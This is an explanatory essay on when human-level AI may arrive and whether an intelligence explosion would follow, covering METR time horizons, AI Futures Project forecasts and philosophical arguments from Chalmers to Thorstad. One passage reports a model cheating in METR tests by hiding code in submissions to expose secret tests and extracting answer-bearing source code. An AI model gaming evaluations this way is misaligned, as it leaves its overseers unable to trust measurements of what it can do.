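METR measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning. According to Understanding AI, one task, speeding up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours.

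People with relevant skills then attempt the tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, as a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains. AI systems attempt the same tasks with no time limit. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to task length. A curve of this kind has the form

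success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. A 16-hour horizon therefore says nothing about how long the AI itself works, which may be minutes or days.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

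| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

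### From two days of work to a year

METR measured Mythos Preview in March 2026 and described its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, or two working days. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, so reaching a horizon of one work-year would take about seven doublings from 16 hours.

How soon that comes depends on the doubling time. METR's original paper found one doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but progress has been faster since 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the older set. The dates below are projected from March 2026, with horizons of 16 hours for 50% success and 3.1 hours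 for 80%.

| Doubling time | One work-year at 50% success | One work-year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 (28 months) | April 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2030 (49 months) | August 2031 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. Across the 95% interval for Mythos Preview, a work-year is 5.2 to 7.9 doublings away, a difference of 11 months if each doubling takes four months.

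The doubling time may change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent fast progress to reinforcement learning, in which a system practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the post forecasts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

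Others expect each doubling to take less time than the last, perhaps because an AI that can plan a month of work needs few new skills to plan a year. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, so this curve reaches an infinite horizon in July 2029. A small assumption about acceleration can therefore largely determine the forecast, and the existing data are too noisy to confirm it or rule it out.

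Simple extrapolation has so far underestimated progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated a 170-day doubling time for task length and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in four years. GPT-5's 80% horizon was then 25 minutes, so this pace implied a little over an hour by April 2026, but Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours. METR had changed its task set in between, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference.

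### Why the trend might not reach human-level AI

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six samples in the two-to-four-hour range behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result, and most came from cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained on such contests could have raised its model's horizon without making it much better at other work. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that the intervals around METR's estimates overlap even for models of plainly different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choices in the analysis also matter more now. Correcting a single statistical mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). These problems cast little doubt on the rise in horizons from seconds to hours over seven years, but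 they make a change of pace over a few months very hard to detect.

By June the measurements had become even harder to make. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the answer.

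Long tasks also differ in kind from short ones. A year-long project involves finding out what the client wants, remembering why earlier attempts failed, and abandoning a plan that no longer makes sense. Separate eight-hour problems test very little of this. METR had no direct human timings for longer work because its original testers had to stop after eight hours.

Messy work causes a related difficulty. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that the tasks cover technical work and reasoning, which are only part of most jobs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how AI systems complete some enormous programming projects by writing many tests and improving the program until it passes them. This strategy fails where nobody can write such tests. The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are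 two or three times shorter than on METR's set, and that the gap is not growing quickly. A constant gap of that size would delay the dates above by only four to six months at the faster pace. The gap could be much larger for work outside AI companies.

METR addressed both problems in November 2026 with a new set of tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the exponential trend continues for some capabilities. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.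 Similarly, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own office work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Reliability may be the largest obstacle to using the trend to date human-level AI. Mythos Preview's two horizons, 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours, imply a value of about 0.8 for b in the formula above. On that curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. If its horizon grew to 2,000 hours and the curve kept its shape, it would reach 99% success on tasks of six or seven hours. These figures come from the far end of a fitted curve and could be quite inaccurate. Still, an AI that completes half of all year-long projects could fall short of a good employee wherever mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Where checking the work is easy, its owner could run it several times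 and keep the attempt that worked.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, turned such trends into a full model of how AI might automate AI research. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents then speed up AI research enough to pass human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The title's date was earlier than some of the authors expected. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's statistical model gave December 2028.

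The group replaced that model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. The new model works in terms of effective compute, the measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It projects the growth of computing power and of the human research workforce, and estimates the effective compute at which AI could take over coding. As AI automates more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. Running the model many times with different parameter values gives a spread of dates for three milestones:

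- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A Superhuman AI Researcher comes close to full automation of AI research, although a company might prefer an all-AI team even if it did a few tasks worse than people. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a stricter standard than human-level AI, so forecasts of its arrival give late estimates for human-level AI.

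| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the required horizon accounts for about six months of the change (1.6 doublings at four months each). This revision rests on his judgment,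 since no one has measured what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

By August the group had concluded that this was a serious flaw. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will speed up. This assumption has a large effect on the forecast. In the December 2025 version, the Automated Coder moves to 2042 if doublings don't speed up. The group therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

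Their simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The uncertain input is present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Using 4 moves the date to September 2027, and using 1.04 moves it to April 2030.

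Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the horizon, revenue and uplift methods, and he took this agreement as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their group's original scenario and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they had revised this to 70–90%. One early critic was right about a specific prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still short of four hours the following spring.

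For the question of whether human-level AI will arrive before 2100, the late end of each forecast matters more than the median. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, and Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. A war or an international ban could cause a delay much longer than the range of dates produced by the model's uncertainty about doubling times.

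### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland's forecast had changed the most, since three months earlier his median for the easier coding milestone had been 2030.

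In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A miss that large is evidence against the AI Futures Model. To illustrate with invented numbers, if someone had been 80% confident in that model and 20% confident in a rival that gave such a speed-up a 40% chance, the updated weights would be 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the AI Futures Model and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 for the rival. Confidence in the AI Futures Model should then fall from 80% to about 29%.

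The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3 AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2. A cautious forecaster would attribute some of the miss to error in the estimate and revise the forecast by less than the full amount.

Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. These gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, only three months away. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later. This procedure makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its parameters are uncertain. When nearly all the histories fail to match, the structure is also in doubt, and the remaining histories come from the part of the model that the team had least reason to trust. They explored several explanations for the mismatch without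 reaching a firm conclusion.

Simpler extrapolations in the same post gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They agree fairly well, but many draw on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, so an error in those sources would affect several at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group was moving in the right direction but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's (2026) observations from September give a reason for such caution. METR found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

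The group moved its date for automated coding several years later in December 2025, then moved its forecasts most of the way back within eleven months. The model is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but its record gives little support to any particular year. The year 2027 should count as a serious possibility, though one that depends heavily on a single recent measurement.

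### A forecast of under 1%

The lowest well-known estimate came from breaking the problem into steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, including physical ones. They multiplied these probabilities:

| Step needed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
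| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
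| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4%, although no single estimate looks absurdly pessimistic. If every step had a probability of 80%, the result would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%.

The main objection was that the steps are not independent. If developers have found the algorithms for AGI, they have probably also made progress on learning speed and cost, and investors have a strong reason to pay for chips. A critic who replied to the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* asked what the 60% probability for algorithms covered. If it already allowed for projects going wrong in practice, the same difficulties were counted again in some of the later steps.

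Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they added that AGI could not help build the chip factories needed to create it. Only its predecessors could help, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that was still too expensive, and experience with those gave no reason to expect a huge acceleration in physical construction. This is a good answer for factories and power stations but a weaker one for algorithms, where METR's November estimate suggests that the predecessors are already helping considerably.

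Since 2023, the steps on learning speed and cost have largely come true in programming and mathematics. AI systems now acquire skills in months of training that take people years, and they do many expert tasks for much less than $25 per hour of equivalent human work. These steps have not yet come true for jobs that depend on judgment or long experience with one employer. The steps on robots and on expanding chip and power supply to the scale described in the paper remain open. War, pandemics, depressions and regulation have not derailed progress so far, but seventeen years remain before the deadline.

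If we grant the paper's steps on algorithms, learning speed and cost for intellectual work, and drop the step on robots because human-level AI does not require them, the remaining estimates give a 17% chance of human-level AI by 2043. Dropping the step on mass production of chips and power raises this to 38%. Mass production determines how many copies can run, which matters for economic growth, but one developer could build human-level AI without it. All the remaining doubt then concerns regulation, war and other disruptions, most of which would delay human-level AI past 2043 without necessarily preventing it before 2100.

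## The philosophical argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Knowing when human-level AI will arrive does not settle whether anything much smarter would follow. The best-known argument that it would comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's short passage about an ultraintelligent machine into separate premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

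1. People will build AI before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or unwillingness. He thinks unwillingness and deliberate prevention are the most likely reasons the prediction would fail.

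The argument's time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect forty years to pass between AI+ and AI++, which would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

### Passing the human level

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine that obeys physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The philosopher John Searle and others object that a simulated brain might not really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behavior alone, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether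 or not it was conscious.

The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our own existence is weak evidence of the odds. Chalmers accepted in his 2012 follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, that this argument should play only a secondary role. The measured progress of AI systems is now better evidence for human-level AI than either argument.

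Chalmers's argument from AI to AI+ assumes that AI will be produced by an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because a perfect copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

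Human intelligence is very unlikely to be close to the highest level possible, because evolution had to work with slow cells and a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal.

### Whether each step can be as large as the last

Most of the disagreement is about the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers imagines a sequence of systems, each designing the next and each exceeding its designer by at least some fixed step. Enough steps of that size will reach any level. To show that the steps would continue, he assumes a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this assumption, if people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence would then rise a hundredfold in 49 generations.

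Chalmers himself says diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21% (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

Halving is a severe rate of decline, though, and the result depends heavily on the rate. In each row below, the first gain is 10%:

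| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Final level (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | 130 |
| 100% | No limit |

If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 98% of the one before, the proportionality thesis is false, yet intelligence still passes a hundredfold increase after about 144 generations. By contrast, if the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each being 10% divided by the number of the generation, intelligence would have no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10^19 generations. Whether AI reaches superintelligence depends on how much intelligence increases before the gains become negligible, and proving that the gains shrink does not show how large that increase will be.

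The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that intelligence would approach a limit if the increases shrank exponentially. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every increase must be at least as large as a fixed minimum. This keeps the argument valid, but it leaves open whether each system could design a successor that much better. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible.

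His positive evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing helped to invent the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. Both criticisms seem right.

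A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that exposes the same weakness. In the parody, a teacher better than any alive today could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, partly because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI developers can change the learner as well as the lessons, which removes that limit but doesn't show that the gains in AI design would stay proportionate.

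Expressing intelligence in percentages also requires a scale, and no agreed scale extends beyond humans. Chalmers notes that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument without the notion of intelligence. This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, increases the power to build systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. It is easier to test, but it allows for a lopsided explosion in which programming improves much more than scientific judgment or political skill.

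### The advantages of digital minds

Another argument does not depend on self-improvement continuing for long. Muehlhauser and Salamon list advantages that a machine would have over a person of the same ability: it could think faster, make copies of itself, use more hardware, edit its own code, and share goals with its copies.

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) explain in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* why speed and copying matter so much. They consider a thousandfold speed-up from electronics a conservative estimate, since neurons exchange signals only about once every millisecond. Human experts have to start from infancy, but a company that has trained one expert machine could copy it and have a team at once. Adding hardware could make the machine's mind larger than one that fits in a skull, and developers could test changes to its code and undo any that failed. Copies with shared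 goals would avoid much of the bargaining and rivalry that slow down human organizations.

Suppose a company ran 10,000 copies of a good researcher at ten times human speed. It would get 100,000 years of research thinking every calendar year, even though no copy was smarter than that researcher. Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms could not be improved.

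The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The Manhattan Project needed uranium, factories and experiments, and faster thinking alone would not have supplied them in a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, accepts this kind of limit. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he suggests that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Copies would also tend to share blind spots, so 10,000 of them would be less useful than 10,000 different experts.

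Even after a large discount, the output could far exceed that of any human organization in fields limited mainly by the supply of skilled thinking. The size of the jump would depend on the cost of running each copy. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that if the first human-level system needed a supercomputer, its owners might manage hundreds of copies at first, but not a million within a couple of years. A jump in output from speed and copying is also different from progress that keeps accelerating.

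### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in terms of investment: if an AI spends its thinking power on improving its thinking power, how much does it get back? He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction with k below 1 dies out, and one with k above 1 grows. Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI:

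- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each equal gain costs exponentially more effort, so millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up without a sudden break.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI rewrites its own software or obtains more computers, and improves again without waiting for new factories.

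The Chicago reactor also shows that the return per round, k, does not determine speed by itself. Its k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. The speed of AI improvement would likewise depend on generation time, the time one round takes, which is far shorter for new software than for new chips.

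Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to evolve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. He calls his short version of the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence against self-improvement fizzling out completely, but natural selection and software engineering find improvements in such different ways that it gives no usable estimate of k for AI.

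Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses a similar idea as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. As AI takes over the design work, its own intelligence adds to optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though this growth could still be slow. In Bostrom's more dramatic scenario, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

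Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing, where capacity had doubled about every 18 months, and he supposed that this had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that chipmakers kept up the pace only by spending far more on research, which means that recalcitrance was rising. This removes the support for Bostrom's dates. The ratio of design effort to recalcitrance is still a useful way to frame the problem, because it shows that progress accelerates only if design effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

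### Innovation as many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued against what he calls a "local" intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead with its AI. Hanson considers this implausible because innovation rarely works that way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most of the value in tools lies in specialized tools, and that organisms and industries improve through "lots of little things". He expects intelligence to be similar. If he is right, a system trying to improve itself alone would be like a firm trying to make everything it now buys from others.

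In MIRI's response to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human minds combine badly, so a single mind doesn't need a thousand times the brainpower to beat a thousand people. But the match is weak evidence about innovation, because a chess move depends on one excellent judgment, while an economy benefits from millions of people knowing different things.

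A stronger answer is that the many small contributions could come from many AI systems. An explosion could spread across a large company, or the whole industry, without any one system getting far ahead of the others. Hanson's own forecasts are compatible with this. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in a month to a year, which is much faster growth than a productivity explosion requires. His objection makes a single breakthrough an unlikely trigger, but it is a much weaker argument against rapid progress across many systems.

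### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, which MIRI's reply quotes at length, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a mind cannot improve in isolation, because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and most of what modern people can do depends on books, machines and institutions. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between individual intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using technology. If most of humanity's power is techne, improving the brain alone may achieve little. Chollet compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He adds that people with exceptional IQs do not acquire exceptional power over the world.

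Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but argues that this does not establish how much it needs. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed all human knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky also rejects the argument from IQ, because all human brains share nearly the same design and the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, so comparing chimpanzees with one another would not show that human brains could get people to the Moon.

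These replies refute the claim that dependence on an environment makes superintelligence impossible, but in practice, feedback from some environments is slow or expensive to get. The rules of Go fully specify the game, and a computer can play it at almost no cost. Medical researchers have to wait for patients to respond to treatment, and no simulation can yet replace that wait. AI research is in between, because its experiments run on computers but the largest ones are slow and expensive.

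Chollet also objects that science has progressed at a roughly linear rate despite exponential growth in the effort devoted to it. He says physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science. He blames human bureaucracy, without offering evidence in his reply, but allows that discoveries in physics may also be running out. He also points out that world output has grown exponentially, which would be hard to explain if bottlenecks always made growth linear.

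A numerical example shows what Chollet's observation leaves open. Suppose every equal step of progress takes twice as much effort as the one before. Human science then needs twice the effort each time to keep a steady pace, which matches his description. Now suppose AI systems supply the effort, and each step also improves the AI systems:

- If each step doubles their research capacity, progress continues at a steady pace.
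- If each step triples it, every step takes two-thirds as long as the one before.
- If each step raises it by only half, every step takes a third longer.

The history of science can indicate how quickly problems get harder. It is much weaker evidence of how much each advance in AI would increase the ability to make the next one, because discoveries in physics did not improve physicists' brains.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

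Thorstad's objections are the most careful, because he grants that AI may reach roughly human level and disputes only the growth that would follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and those that remain are hard for humans and AI systems alike. Even a mild decline in returns becomes severe over many rounds of self-improvement.

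The natural reply is that AI would also provide better researchers, and many more of them. Whether they would keep up as new ideas become harder to find is an empirical question. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people than against predictions of machines that only outperform the best experts in nearly every field.

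A separate problem is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky gives the same answer, and contrasts such agents with uranium bricks, which do not try to push out the rod that is slowing their reaction. But workarounds take time to find, and some require new factories.

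Whether a bottleneck would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on its size. If it limited the speed-up to tenfold, ten years of progress could still happen in one year, which would be an intelligence explosion. If half of the work could not be sped up at all, the limit would be twofold, and there would be no explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel argued in 2011 that the slow part was probably small, since companies complained about a shortage of scientists and not about slow physical processes. This argument is weaker for AI today, when many researchers name computing power as the main constraint.

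Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction. The gains look linear partly because of the scales used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means an expected score of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now one such measure. But developers used exponentially more computing power to achieve that growth, so it does not show that AI can sustain such growth by improving itself.

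Accelerating trends can also end. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has slowed instead. This is a good reason to distrust any curve that rises to infinity, including Bostrom's, but a weaker reason to reject superintelligence. The population still more than doubled between 1900 and 1975, and AI could likewise improve greatly before leveling off.

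### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. He finds no AI system that has kept improving itself without human direction, and attributes every major advance from 2023 to 2025 to human researchers. Progress followed smooth trends with no sudden acceleration. It also became more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

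The test scores are poor evidence, because a score nearing its maximum has to rise more slowly. Loosemore and Goertzel answered the larger complaint in 2011. In their view, the explosion begins only when a machine can do the work of an AI research laboratory. Until then, human thinking sets the pace of research, so believers and sceptics should both expect ordinary progress. The sixty years are evidence that such a machine is hard to build, but very little evidence about what it would do once built.

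If its defenders could always give this answer, the hypothesis would be untestable. It therefore has to make a prediction about the period before AI research is fully automated, and the obvious one is that progress will speed up as AI does more of the work. El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025. METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic a year later, mostly due to AI. The estimate is uncertain and the speed-up is well short of an explosion, but it is the kind of feedback that El Louadi said no one had seen.

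### From possibility to probability

The philosophical argument gives good reason to think an intelligence explosion is possible. None of the objections shows that human minds are near a natural limit, or that machines able to do AI research could not improve their successors. The argument also shows that the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much each one adds to research capacity, how much of the work cannot be sped up, and how long each generation takes.

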